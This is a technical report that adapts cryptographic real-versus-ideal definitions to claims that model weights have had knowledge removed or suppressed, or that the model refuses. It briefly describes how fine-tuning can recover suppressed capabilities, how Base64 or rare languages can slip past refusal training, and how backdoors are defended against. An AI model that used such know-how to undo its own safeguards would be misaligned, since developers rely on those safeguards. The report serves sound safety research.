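# Specifying what a safety intervention on model weights guarantees: real-versus-ideal definitions for removal, suppression and refusal

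## What a real-versus-ideal definition is, and what it is asked to do for model weights

A real-versus-ideal definition states what a system guarantees by comparing it with an imaginary system that is safe by construction. Whoever writes one describes the imaginary system, names a class of adversaries, and claims that no adversary in that class can tell the two systems apart, or do more damage with the real one. Cryptographers have defined security this way since the 1980s, first for encryption and later for almost any joint task between parties who don't trust each other. AI developers make similarly ambitious claims when they say that they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model or suppressed some behaviour in it, or that the model refuses harmful requests. They usually support these claims with test scores. No published work appears to give a complete ideal system for such claims.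 The closest are definitions of data deletion, indistinguishability tests for unlearning, and security games for language models.

### Weights and the interventions on them

A large language model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple interconnected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights over a very large body of examples so that the network makes fewer mistakes. Developers don't write the model's knowledge into it line by line, so they can't remove a piece of it by deleting a line. A person with weight access has the weights and can run, inspect or retrain the model at will, while a person with query access can only send inputs and read outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch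 costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. It also warns that developers cannot recall released weights and that the safeguards on such models are easier to remove.

Here, an intervention is any change to a model's training or weights that is meant to make the model safer. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the network learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. In pretraining-data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous topic from the collection before this phase, so that the model never learns from them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, using sample refusals or rankings of its answers. Unlearning aims to erase the influence of particular training data from a trained model without the expense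 of retraining it. It usually starts from a forget set of examples of what the model should lose and a retain set of examples of what it should keep. This report calls the model before an intervention the original model and the model after it the treated model.

Fine-tuning is also the obvious way to attack a treated model whose weights are public. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This result is substantial, but it covers only the attacks the researchers ran. A guarantee would also have to cover attacks that nobody has run yet, which requires a definition.

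### From "nothing is learned" to an ideal world

Cryptography was once in a comparable position. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes how early designers defended their algorithms with heuristic arguments and considered them secure until somebody found an attack. The public-key schemes of the 1970s relied on functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) showed that this property is a weak guarantee. A function that is hard to invert on random inputs can still be easy to invert on English sentences, and it can reveal parts of a message even when it protects the message as a whole. One of the paper's examples is raising a fixed number to a secret power x modulo a large prime. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover x from the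 result, but anyone can compute the last binary digit of x.

Their replacement was semantic security. At the conference where they first presented it, Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, stated the aim absolutely: an adversary who has the ciphertext can obtain no information about the message. The 1984 article opens with a comparison instead. Whatever anyone can efficiently compute about the message with the ciphertext, they can also efficiently compute without it. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on the technique, explains why the comparison is needed. An adversary may know beforehand that the message is in English, and that is no fault of the encryption scheme. The comparison subtracts whatever the adversary knew already. Formally, for every efficient adversary A there must be an efficient algorithm A′ that never sees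 the ciphertext and for which

Pr[A(ciphertext, length, h) = f] < Pr[A′(length, h) = f] + 1/p(n).

Here f is any fact about the message that the adversary wants to learn, h is any side information it holds, and n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key. The inequality must hold for every polynomial p once n is large enough, so the permitted gap shrinks very fast as keys get longer.

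The same subtraction matters for a model that is supposed to have forgotten something. A model that never saw a dangerous document could still work out a good deal from ordinary biology textbooks, so only what the treated model can do beyond that counts against it.

In 1987, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *How to Play Any Mental Game* extended the comparison from encryption, which involves one secret and one eavesdropper, to joint tasks. Suppose several people want the sum of their private numbers without revealing the numbers. If they had a trusted outsider, they could each hand over a number and the outsider would announce the total. A protocol succeeds if it gives them the right total without the outsider, and no coalition learns more than the total and its own inputs imply. The paper also mentions a degenerate case. If the outsider's job is to announce all the inputs, the privacy requirement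 holds vacuously. This case matters when judging any real-versus-ideal claim, because any system counts as secure if the ideal is permissive enough.

Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, turned the trusted outsider into a general program, the ideal functionality, which can answer repeatedly, remember earlier inputs, and disclose chosen facts to the adversary. He describes the ideal process as a "formal specification" of the task. The tester, which he calls the environment, represents everything outside the system. It picks the inputs, reads the outputs and exchanges messages with the adversary throughout. Protocols that pass this severe test keep their guarantee when other protocols run alongside them.

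### A channel that leaks only length

Canetti's functionality for sending a secret message illustrates the parts of a real-versus-ideal definition. Alice wants to send Bob a message m. They share a secret key, and Eve can read what they send each other but not alter it.

In the real world, Alice encrypts m and sends the ciphertext, Bob decrypts it, and Eve sees the ciphertext. The ideal world has no ciphertext. Alice gives m to the ideal functionality, which passes it to Bob and reveals to Eve only that Alice has sent Bob a message of a certain length. The specification includes this leak because ordinary encryption hides neither the length of a message nor the fact that somebody sent one, so it could not meet an ideal that concealed both. Canetti lets whoever writes the specification choose what leaks. If the entire message leaks, the functionality still guarantees that Bob gets what Alice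 sent, but it provides no secrecy.

Eve could tell a ciphertext from a bare number, so the definition uses a simulator, an algorithm that takes only what is available in the ideal world and reproduces what the adversary would have obtained in the real one. Lindell's simulator for encryption generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeros of the right length, and gives Eve the result. If she cannot tell this from the real ciphertext, she would reach any given conclusion about as often from the encrypted zeros, which contain nothing of m, as from the real one.

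A distinguisher D puts the imitation to the test. It chooses m, looks at everything that Bob and Eve receive, and outputs 1 for "real" or 0 for "ideal". Its advantage is

|Pr[D outputs 1 in the real world] − Pr[D outputs 1 in the ideal world]|.

The channel is secure if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage, meaning one that falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p once n is large enough.

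Suppose the encryption revealed the last bit of the message. D picks m at random and answers "real" whenever the revealed bit matches the last bit of m. The bits always match in the real world, but they match only half the time in the ideal world, where the simulator knows only the length of m. D's advantage is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and no simulator can lower it. The scheme fails the definition even though nobody had listed revealing the last bit as a forbidden attack.

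Cryptographers can prove a scheme secure with a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also break an assumption it relies on. Suppose Alice masks her message with the output of a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random key into a long string that looks random. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the generator's output from true randomness. Anyone who could distinguish the two worlds with more than negligible advantage could use the same procedure to do just that.

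For model weights, the adversary in the real world interacts with the treated model. In the ideal world, it interacts with a reference model, such as one trained without the dangerous data, or with an ideal functionality that answers or declines by a fixed rule. The security argument for the channel depends on a key that Alice and Bob have and Eve lacks. But an adversary who has downloaded a treated model has all of it, so there may be no secret for a proof to depend on.

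### Properties, games and simulations

The simplest kind of security definition is a property of outputs and involves no simulator. Villa and colleagues write this property as a predicate φ, which returns true or false for a given result. They split it into a condition for helpfulness and a condition for harmlessness, both of which must hold. A predicate can require, for example, that an answer contain no working exploit. Even this kind of definition is harder to write than it looks, because, as Villa and colleagues concede, nobody can define usefulness or correctness algorithmically for a general-purpose system. A predicate on an answer also doesn't cover what the model could have produced under a different prompt.

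A security game adds an adversary. It is a contest with fixed rules in which a challenger sets up the system, the adversary uses the powers allowed under the rules, and the definition limits the adversary's chance of winning. In the game that Villa and colleagues propose for AI systems, whoever makes a claim specifies whether the adversary can see the model, inject material into its training, or inject text when it is in use. They pair this with a completeness game, which tests whether the system behaves as expected when nobody attacks it. Without a test like this, a model that refused every request would count as perfectly harmless. A game covers every strategy within the stated powers, including those nobody has thought of, but it excludes only the kind of win defined in its rules.

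A simulation statement lists what is allowed. *How To Simulate It*, the MPC Study Group's short note on Lindell's tutorial, explains that the ideal functionality sets out the attacks the adversary may carry out, and the proof has to exclude all others. Such a statement also ties secrecy to correctness, since the distinguisher is given both what Bob receives and what Eve sees. However, somebody has to write the ideal down in full and then exhibit a simulator, which is hard to do for a trained network. In practice, simulation-based and game-based definitions often support each other. For example, the simulation proof for encryption reduces to a game in which the adversary tries to tell an encryption of m from an encryption of zeros.

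### The recipe, and what a benchmark score leaves out

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, a course at MIT, teach the steps behind these definitions. The researcher defines the task, models the adversary, and defines what it means for a solution to be secure, then builds a solution and proves, by reduction, that it is secure under a stated assumption. The assumption may be that some computation is hard, that not all the parties collude, or that a piece of hardware is trustworthy. If security proves impossible, the researcher weakens the definition or the adversary, or looks for a new kind of assumption, and readers can see which. They propose the same steps for machine learning, though the two fields have different habits. In *Cryptography and AI*, a conference talk, Vaikuntanathan calls cryptography theory-first, adversarial and maximalist, and machine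 learning empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. He adds that there is still no definition of alignment, the match between a model's goals and people's.

Reporting a benchmark score for unlearning or refusal skips every step of the recipe. Suppose a treated model scores 25 per cent, the level of chance, on a four-option multiple-choice test on dangerous biology whose correct answers are spread evenly over the options. A model that never learned the subject would score about the same, and so would a model that can answer every question correctly but has learned to always pick option A. A distinguisher given only the score would have an advantage near zero in telling these two models apart, but it might separate them almost every time if it could put the same questions in open form.

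The example is invented, but published work describes the same problem. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes most gradient-based unlearning methods as behavioural suppression. Standard prompts no longer elicit the knowledge, but it may persist in the weights, where adversarial prompts can recover it. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", criticises benchmarks on related grounds. Many benchmarks reward a model for not disclosing the answer to a forget prompt, which a developer can achieve without removing any of the data's influence. They can also miss abilities derived from the forgotten material. The paper would reserve the term for the claim that, given training data D and a precisely specified forget set F, the treated model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained on D without F.

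Benchmark scores can also hide damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes that WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, uses the general-knowledge test MMLU as its retain set, and that few MMLU questions cover topics close to the forget set. An intervention could therefore destroy a model's knowledge of harmless microbiology and barely change its overall MMLU score. Refusal training has a similar gap in coverage. Villa and colleagues describe how safety training done mostly in plain English may not carry over to less common languages or to encodings such as Base64, even though the model can read them.

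Benchmarks still have value, and a single successful attack can refute a guarantee. But a benchmark score can support a guarantee only once someone has stated the guarantee, which requires answering five questions.

A claim that a model is "safe" needs a reference model or an ideal functionality for comparison, and the degenerate case of Goldreich and colleagues shows that this choice can make the claim empty. The claim must also specify the adversary, which Vaikuntanathan breaks down into access, goals and measure of success; a claim that holds against people typing prompts may fail against people who have the weights. It must specify the tests, because the distinguisher may be given a multiple-choice letter, a long conversation, or the model's behaviour after further training. It must also state how much error is allowed. Cryptographers can let the security parameter grow until the advantage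 is negligible, but a released model has one fixed size, so its developer has to give a specific number. Finally, the claim must specify the system around the model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude that evaluations of a model do not yet establish removal once that system includes external memory or retrieved documents, or once the model is updated again.

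## Writing removal, suppression and refusal as three different statements

A developer who says that a model no longer has a dangerous capability may mean removal, suppression or refusal. Removal means that the capability is gone from the weights, so even someone who downloads the model gets no help from it. Suppression means only that the capability doesn't appear in the model's answers. Refusal means that the model still has the full capability but refuses to use it. The three claims require different comparisons and adversaries, and a model can meet one of them while failing the others.

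### A model that must lose its Korean

An experiment with two languages makes the differences easy to see. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on two billion tokens of web text, half of it English and half Korean, and then tried to make it lose its Korean. Korean is harmless, but it can stand in for a dangerous capability because anyone can measure it, by checking how well a model predicts Korean text it has not seen. The researchers could also train a second model of the same design on the English half alone. In the vocabulary used here, the bilingual model is the original model and the English-only model is the reference model. (Lee and colleagues call the bilingual one the "reference model" and the English-only one the "oracle".)

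### How policy and research texts draw the line

Researchers and policy specialists already distinguish removal from control of outputs, but in words rather than formulas. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing the effect of training data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs, and argue that neither achieves the other. If a developer deletes every record containing a phone number and retrains from scratch, the new model might still produce that number from general patterns in phone numbers. A filter can block the number in outputs, but it leaves the model unchanged.

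The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought together academic experts and data protection regulators in July 2025 to discuss the same question. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, report that developers were not yet routinely using unlearning and mostly relied on filters to keep unwanted material from users. One expert objected that people can get around filters, so what a model stores should matter regardless of what it normally outputs.

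The survey *SoK* (2025) sorts unlearning methods by whether they aim for removal or suppression. It suggests that data protection law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. The claim about suppression is plausible for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but much less so for one whose weights are public. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* adds an intermediate level, where an intervention has weakened the knowledge inside the model but an attacker can still recover part of it.

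Bogen and colleagues count refusal training and output filters as forms of suppression. *Position* lists refusal separately from methods that make particular outputs less likely, and calls for every claim to specify its guarantee and its reference model. A formal statement needs this finer distinction because a model that declines to speak Korean behaves quite differently from one that never learned any.

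### The three statements

O is the original bilingual model, R is the English-only reference model, and T is the treated model, which the developer makes from O. The three formulations below are new and apply simulators and distinguishers from cryptography to model weights.

The removal claim concerns an adversary who holds the weights of T. For every adversary A with budget b, there must be a simulator S with a budget of at most b + c such that

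Pr[A(weights of T) passes K] ≤ Pr[S(weights of R) passes K] + g.

K is a test of Korean. The adversary may fine-tune the weights, edit them or combine them with other software, and then submits the resulting program, which passes if it predicts unseen Korean text well enough. The allowance c covers small overheads of the simulator, and g is the gap the developer permits. If the guarantee holds, any ability in Korean that someone can get out of the treated model could have been obtained with about the same effort from a model that never read any Korean.

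The budget counts both computing time and Korean training text. If the simulator had no limit, it could train R on Korean until it passed the test, and the claim would hold for any treated model, even an unchanged O. A very large b also makes the claim uninformative, since an adversary with a billion tokens of Korean and enough computing time to train on them doesn't need T. So a removal claim is informative only about adversaries who would find it hard to build the capability from scratch.

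The suppression claim gives the adversary a prompt box and no weights. For every distinguisher D that sends at most q prompts and computes for at most t steps,

|Pr[D outputs 1 when it queries T] − Pr[D outputs 1 when it queries R]| ≤ g.

This means that someone who can only send prompts cannot tell whether the treated model T or the English-only model R is replying. The comparison runs in both directions and covers both English and Korean prompts. R still produces some output for a Korean prompt, however poor, and T has to produce the same kind of output. If T politely declined instead, the sender could immediately distinguish it from R.

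The refusal claim uses an ideal functionality instead of a reference model. The functionality is a wrapper around O, with a harm predicate H that returns 1 for harmful exchanges:

1. Receive a prompt x and run O on it to get an answer y.
2. If H(x, y) = 1, return "decline".
3. Otherwise return y.

The claim is that every distinguisher within the limits q and t has an advantage of at most g in telling T from this wrapper. Informally, the treated model answers as the original would, except that it declines whenever the exchange counts as harmful.

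In the example, H returns 1 whenever the prompt or the answer contains Korean. Even this rule takes some care to write, because a program can easily detect Korean script, but users can also write Korean in Latin letters or in an encoding such as Base64. For real dangers, it is an open question whether anyone can compute H. A trained model phrases its refusals in many ways, while the wrapper uses only one phrase, so the specifier has to convert every refusal to the same symbol before passing it to D. Otherwise, D can distinguish the two by phrasing alone. Because H judges one exchange at a time, the ideal permits any harm that a user can assemble from harmless answers.

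### Which claim implies which

A developer who could show that T and R have the same distribution of weights would get removal and suppression together. *Position* calls this exact unlearning and notes that developers can rarely achieve it for large models. It also gives a looser version, borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting how much one person's data can affect a result. For every set W of possible weights,

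Pr[T ∈ W] ≤ e^ε Pr[R ∈ W] + δ,

and the same must hold with T and R exchanged. The removal claim follows quickly. For any adversary A, some weights lead to a pass on the Korean test and others don't. The inequality applies to those that do, so A passes with T at most e^ε times as often as with R, plus δ. The simulator can therefore be A itself, running on R, and the gap g is at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Suppression follows in the same way, since anyone with the weights can also run the model on prompts. *Position* allows closeness to be measured on outputs instead of weights, but then the argument yields only suppression.

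Suppression does not imply removal. Lee and colleagues trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the outputs nearly matched. They then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each point. The copying model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model. A model trained on the same copying task from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So two models with nearly identical outputs differed greatly in how much Korean an attacker could recover. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern when the model was meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

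Agreement on sampled text is weaker than the suppression claim, which covers any prompts the distinguisher chooses. A hypothetical model can satisfy the full claim if it contains both R and O but multiplies everything O contributes by a single weight set to zero. Its outputs are exactly those of R, so no distinguisher with query access has any advantage. But an adversary with the weights can change the zero to a one, switch off R, and recover the original model.

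Removal does not imply suppression either. If R is edited so that every reply ends with an asterisk, a distinguisher can tell the edited model from R with one prompt. But the edited model is no more useful for Korean than R, because the simulator can make the same edit to R and then run the adversary on the result. Removal also covers adversaries who hold the weights but only send prompts, so someone with only query access can't get appreciably more Korean from T than the simulator gets from R.

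Refusal implies neither removal nor suppression. The ideal for refusal is a wrapper around the whole original model, so anyone who obtains the weights can discard the wrapper and use the model. It also does not meet the definition of suppression, because it declines where R would attempt an answer.

Conversely, a model can meet both removal and suppression and still not refuse. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer retrains a model without one person's records. A user then types in public facts about that person, and the model combines them with what it learned from similar people to reveal the person's state of health. Likewise, a user might paste a Korean grammar and a word list into the prompt and ask for a translation. If R can manage the task with this help, T may manage it too without violating removal or suppression, but the refusal claim requires T to decline.

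The examples compare as follows.

| Treated model | Removal | Suppression | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R itself, trained only on English | Yes | Yes | No |
| O after training to copy R's outputs | No | Yes, on the text tested | No |
| R with an asterisk after each reply | Yes | No | No |
| The ideal wrapper, with its weights released | No | No | Yes |
| A model with random weights | Yes, unless there is a utility clause | No | No |

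### The utility clause

A model with random weights meets the removal claim perfectly, even though it cannot use Korean or English. The simulator ignores R, draws its own random weights and runs the adversary on them. The adversary does exactly as well on these weights as on the real model's, so the gap is zero. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) report an experimental counterpart in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They fine-tuned several versions of BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and counted the steps each needed to recover a target task. Judged by resistance alone, the best version was a useless one with random weights. It had not recovered the task after 1,000 steps, while a control without earlier training on the task needed about 75.

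Bogen and colleagues note that one can make unlearning effective by removing so much that the model can't produce anything useful, though they doubt that this deserves to count as success. The removal claim therefore needs a second condition, which is also a new formulation:

U(T) ≥ U(R) − u.

U is the score on stated tests of what the model should keep, here its English, and u is the loss the developer accepts. The suppression claim needs no separate usefulness condition if R is a useful model, because T must match R on English prompts too. The refusal claim covers usefulness by requiring T to answer harmless prompts as O would.

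*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) pairs the two conditions in a definition for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into an otherwise accurate model. The defender starts from a suspect model and produces a new one. The ideal is a distribution of clean models that the defender chooses without reference to the suspect model, such as the distribution an honest training procedure would produce. The security condition requires the defender's output to be distributed almost like the clean models, and the accuracy condition requires its error to stay below a stated level. This is probably the closest published definition to a real-versus-ideal definition of removing something from a model. Its security condition is two-sided, though, so a random model would usually fail it even without the accuracy condition. The removal claim requires only that T be no more useful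 than R for Korean, so it would admit many kinds of broken models without a utility clause.

Developers may prefer to measure utility against O, since customers will compare the treated model with the one they had before. *Position* argues for comparing with the reference model. Its example is a model trained on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission. If those traces made the model better at mathematics generally, removing their influence must also remove that improvement. Similarly, O may be able to state facts about Seoul in English because it was trained on the Korean documents. R can't state those facts, so a clause requiring T to match O on them would conflict with removing the documents' influence.

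Whether the developer wants this loss depends on what they mean by Korean. Lee and colleagues aim to remove a capability, and treat their forget set as examples of it. The definition in *Position* requires removing everything the model learned only from the forget set. A developer who wants to remove the language but keep the facts needs a different reference model, perhaps one trained on English translations.

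Even with a utility clause, the removal claim doesn't guarantee that recovery will be slow. Rosati and colleagues define recovery time as the smallest number of updates an attack needs to bring the expected error on its target data down to a stated level. For a family of attacks, the recovery time is that of the fastest one. They then construct a model that carries no information about the target at release but recovers in a single update. The input x is either −1 or 1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model outputs ax, where a is its only weight for this task. At release a = 0, so the model outputs 0 for both inputs, which gives no information about the answer. The error is (a − 1)²/2, whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct. Separate weights can handle the useful tasks and stay unchanged throughout,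 so a utility clause does not exclude this example.

If the reference model also starts at a = 0, this treated model satisfies the removal claim with no gap. An attacker gains nothing from it that they couldn't get just as fast from the reference. This is the right result for the intervention, but it doesn't mean the capability is slow to recover. A developer who wants to promise slow recovery must also state a minimum recovery time and the family of attacks it covers.

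### The closest published game for refusal

Villa and colleagues define a security game that is close to the refusal claim, although it has no original model on the ideal side. They divide an AI system into two phases, LEARN and INFER. LEARN builds a model from data in one or more rounds, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. INFER produces a result from the model, a user prompt and a context, which may include the developer's instructions or retrieved documents. The predicate φ is evaluated on the result, the prompt and the context together. In the Korean example, φ would be true if the system declined a Korean request or gave a good answer to an English one.

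The completeness game has no attacker. The challenger runs LEARN. An algorithm B that has not seen the model writes a prompt and a context, and INFER computes the result. The system is p-complete if, for every efficient B, φ accepts the result with probability at least p.

In the security game, an adversary takes B's place. A set of flags called ATK switches on the powers already described, and a further flag lets the adversary query the finished model before choosing its final prompt. The adversary wins if φ rejects the result. A second predicate, ψ, cancels trivial wins. For example, an adversary who controls the training data could win trivially by teaching the model that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

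Even without an attack, a p-complete system may produce invalid results with probability up to 1 − p, so the game measures an adversary against that baseline:

Adv = Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − p).

The system is secure to level ε if no efficient adversary with the stated powers has an advantage above ε. If p is 0.96 and the best adversary gets an invalid result 30 per cent of the time, its advantage is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.

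Because of the baseline, it is essential to report p together with ε. An adversary's probability of winning is at most 1, so its advantage can never exceed p. Even a very weak system with p = 0.1 is therefore secure to level 0.1 against every adversary. The definition of completeness also needs interpretation because "every efficient B", read literally, includes an algorithm that always prints a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Its success would lower p and so reduce the measured advantage of later attacks. A specifier should therefore say which prompts count as ordinary use.

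Villa and colleagues also leave φ, which they call "not implementable", to the specifier. They prove a theorem about building a system from parts that meet its criteria separately, but users, developers and regulators may disagree about what the criteria should be. The flags describe kinds of access but don't specify a number of queries or an amount of computing, beyond the general requirement that the adversary be efficient.

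The game also allows fewer uses of the weights than the removal claim does. An adversary that sees the model can study its weights to find a good prompt, but INFER then runs the model unaltered, so this version of the game doesn't cover someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy. The game could include fine-tuning as another round of LEARN in which the adversary controls the data. ψ would then have to distinguish an attacker who exploits something left in the weights from one who only teaches the model Korean. The removal claim makes this distinction by comparing T with R, and ψ would need a similar comparison.

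This game's security can be derived from the refusal claim by the following argument only if the distinguisher can compute φ. Suppose the ideal wrapper almost always satisfies φ, and an adversary with query access often makes T violate it. A distinguisher could run that adversary, apply φ to the result and answer "T" whenever φ rejects. If nobody can compute φ, a treated model might resemble the wrapper in every test that anyone can run and still give more harmful answers.

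### A template for a claim

Much of a specification is detail that a general claim leaves out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm. A budget should therefore include all of these, along with the amount of data. *Deep Ignorance* gives its tested limit in both steps and tokens, and suggests that good training data may be harder for attackers to obtain than computing time.

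The template below is also new. Its entries follow the parts of the three statements, and a final entry covers the system around the model. A developer who makes two claims about the same model should fill it in twice.

| Entry | To complete |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Starting from the original model ____, the developer changed its training or weights by ____. |
| Claim | Removal, suppression or refusal of ____, as measured by ____. |
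| Reference | The comparison is with a model trained on ____, or with a wrapper around the original model using the harm predicate ____. |
| Access and budget | The adversary has query access or weight access, and may use up to ____ queries, ____ computing time, ____ training examples and these methods of attack: ____. The simulator, if there is one, may use ____ more. |
| Permitted tests | The distinguisher or examiner may observe ____ and may run ____. |
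| Bound | The gap or advantage is at most ____. If the claim includes a minimum recovery time, it is ____ updates to reach ____. |
| Utility clause | On ____, the treated model scores no more than ____ below ____. |
| Conditions of use | The claim holds while the weights are ____, the surrounding system includes ____, and nobody has ____ since the evaluation. |

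## Choosing the reference model

A removal claim is only as demanding as its reference model. An English-only reference sets a high standard for the treated bilingual model. If the reference had also been trained on some Korean novels, the treated model could keep a fair amount of Korean and still pass. A developer has four main candidates for the reference: a model retrained without the forget set, a model trained on a corpus filtered to exclude the whole topic, a model of the same size that never had the capability, and the tools that anyone can already get. Retraining has the most developed theory, much of which concerns deleting personal records.

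### Deletion as if the data had never arrived

Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to erase their data, but they don't define erasure precisely. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) try to give an honest company a way to check whether it has complied. Deleting a file may not be enough, because if a server stores files side by side, the gap left in its memory can reveal the deleted file's size and perhaps its owner. They therefore require deletion to leave the company, and everyone who deals with it, as they would have been if the company had never received the data.

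Their definition has three parties. The data collector is the company's system. The requester sends it data and later asks it to delete all of that data. The environment stands for the rest of the world, which includes other users and an adversary looking for traces of the deleted data. The comparison works as follows:

1. In the real world, the requester and the environment both deal with the collector. The environment can send messages to the requester, but the requester can't reply.
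2. Before the real world ends, the requester asks the collector to delete everything it has sent.
3. The ideal world has the same collector and the same environment, but the requester stays silent from beginning to end.
4. A distinguisher D receives the collector's memory, C, and the environment's view, E, which records what the environment sent and received. D tries to tell which world they came from.

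The collector is deletion-compliant if, for every efficient requester and environment and every D,

|Pr[D(C, E) = 1 in the real world] − Pr[D(C, E) = 1 in the ideal world]| ≤ ε(λ),

where λ is the security parameter and ε is negligible. The main version of the definition puts no limit on D's computing power.

Garg and colleagues point out that this ideal world, unlike Canetti's, contains no ideal functionality. The same collector runs in both worlds, and only its input changes. Retraining has the same form, because the developer runs one training procedure with and without the forget set. This is convenient because nobody has to write down what a safe system would do, but anything the collector does when the requester is silent counts as acceptable, however harmful it is.

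The ban on messages from the requester to the environment is needed because some data depends on other data. Suppose the collector uses a secret key to turn each user's name into a pseudonym. A user registers under her real name, opens a second account with the pseudonym as its name, and then asks the collector to delete only the first account. The collector can still recover her real name from the second account, but it had no way of knowing that the accounts were connected. The ban excludes such cases, because only the requester can reuse the replies it gets from the collector, and the collector must delete everything the requester sends. Web text is full of such dependencies, since people quote, summarise and discuss each other's documents, so a developer can't rule them out by assumption.

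The definition also assumes that the collector is honest. Garg and colleagues note that a dishonest collector could always keep a secret copy, so in general a collector cannot prove to a user that it has deleted anything.

### Alice's post on a public bulletin board

The definition requires secrecy as well as deletion, because the distinguisher sees the environment's view. Suppose Alice posts a message on a public bulletin board, Bob reads it, and Alice then deletes her account. Bob has seen the message in the real world but not in the ideal one, so the distinguisher can always tell the two worlds apart. No working bulletin board can satisfy the definition, even if it erases every trace of Alice from its own memory. Perfect retraining can fail in the same way if the company publishes its model both before and after Alice's request, since Bob can compare the two versions. Garg and colleagues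 offer a conditional definition for cases where third parties also delete what they receive. It works for a company that rents storage from a larger one, but not for a public bulletin board.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, drop the secrecy requirement. They give a simulator the environment's view of its dealings with the collector. The simulator must produce a memory state that a distinguisher with the same view cannot tell from the collector's real memory. So the collector may remember something about Alice only if others could already have learned it from their own dealings with the collector. For the bulletin board, the simulator starts with an empty list, replays everyone else's posts and deletions, and outputs the result. This matches the real memory if the board has removed Alice's posts and its storage is history-independent, meaning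 that its memory layout reveals only the current contents.

Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge that a collector could satisfy their definition trivially by sending its entire memory to every user, because the simulator could then copy the memory from the view. They set this case aside because they are concerned with honest collectors. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, reply that ordinary features can have a similar effect. If the board keeps read receipts or pushes new posts to its users, it can keep Alice's post permanently once somebody has read it and still satisfy the definition. Applying the definition to model weights is a new step, and it shows the weakness clearly. A developer who has already published the original bilingual model could keep it unchanged, because everything in it is already public.

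Cohen and colleagues propose a middle course, deletion-as-control. The collector may use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. Afterwards, its memory may depend on her data only through the effects that the data has already had on other people. They record the messages that the environment sent to the collector in the real world, and in the ideal world a dummy replays exactly those messages while Alice is absent. A simulator then chooses new random bits R′ for the collector in place of its original bits R. The definition has two conditions:

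1. R′ and R have nearly the same distribution, in the (ε, δ) sense that *Position* uses for unlearning.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the collector ends in exactly the same state as in the real world.

The definition requires a plausible explanation of the collector's state in which Alice never took part. One of their examples is a collector that starts with a random string of bits R and combines each message with it by XOR, an operation that flips a bit wherever the message has a 1. If Alice's messages combine to a and everyone else's to b, the final state is R ⊕ a ⊕ b. The simulator sets R′ = R ⊕ a, so that b alone leads to the same state. R′ is as random as R, so the collector complies perfectly even though it ignores deletion requests.

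On the bulletin board, deletion-as-control requires the collector to remove Alice's post. If Bob has copied her words into his own post, his copy may stay, because the dummy replays Bob's messages word for word. This division of responsibility is sensible for a website but less well suited to dangerous knowledge, since a copy of a weapon recipe is as harmful as the original.

Cohen and colleagues show that a company can also satisfy deletion-as-control by training a model with differential privacy and then doing nothing when somebody asks for deletion. Differential privacy ensures that no single record has much effect on the result. Even if every contributor leaves, the model can remain as accurate as before, whereas retraining on the empty dataset would give a useless one. Each person has the promised protection, but for a group, it weakens as the group grows. If ε is 0.1 for one document,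 the probability of any outcome can change by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. For a forget set of 100 documents, ε rises to 10 and the factor to e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to give any real protection. Cohen and colleagues accept that differential privacy should not shield a company that must give up all benefit from improperly obtained data, as the US Federal Trade Commission required of the photo-sharing app Everalbum in 2021. Removing a dangerous topic is also a group deletion, so retraining is the better starting point.

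### Retraining without the forget set

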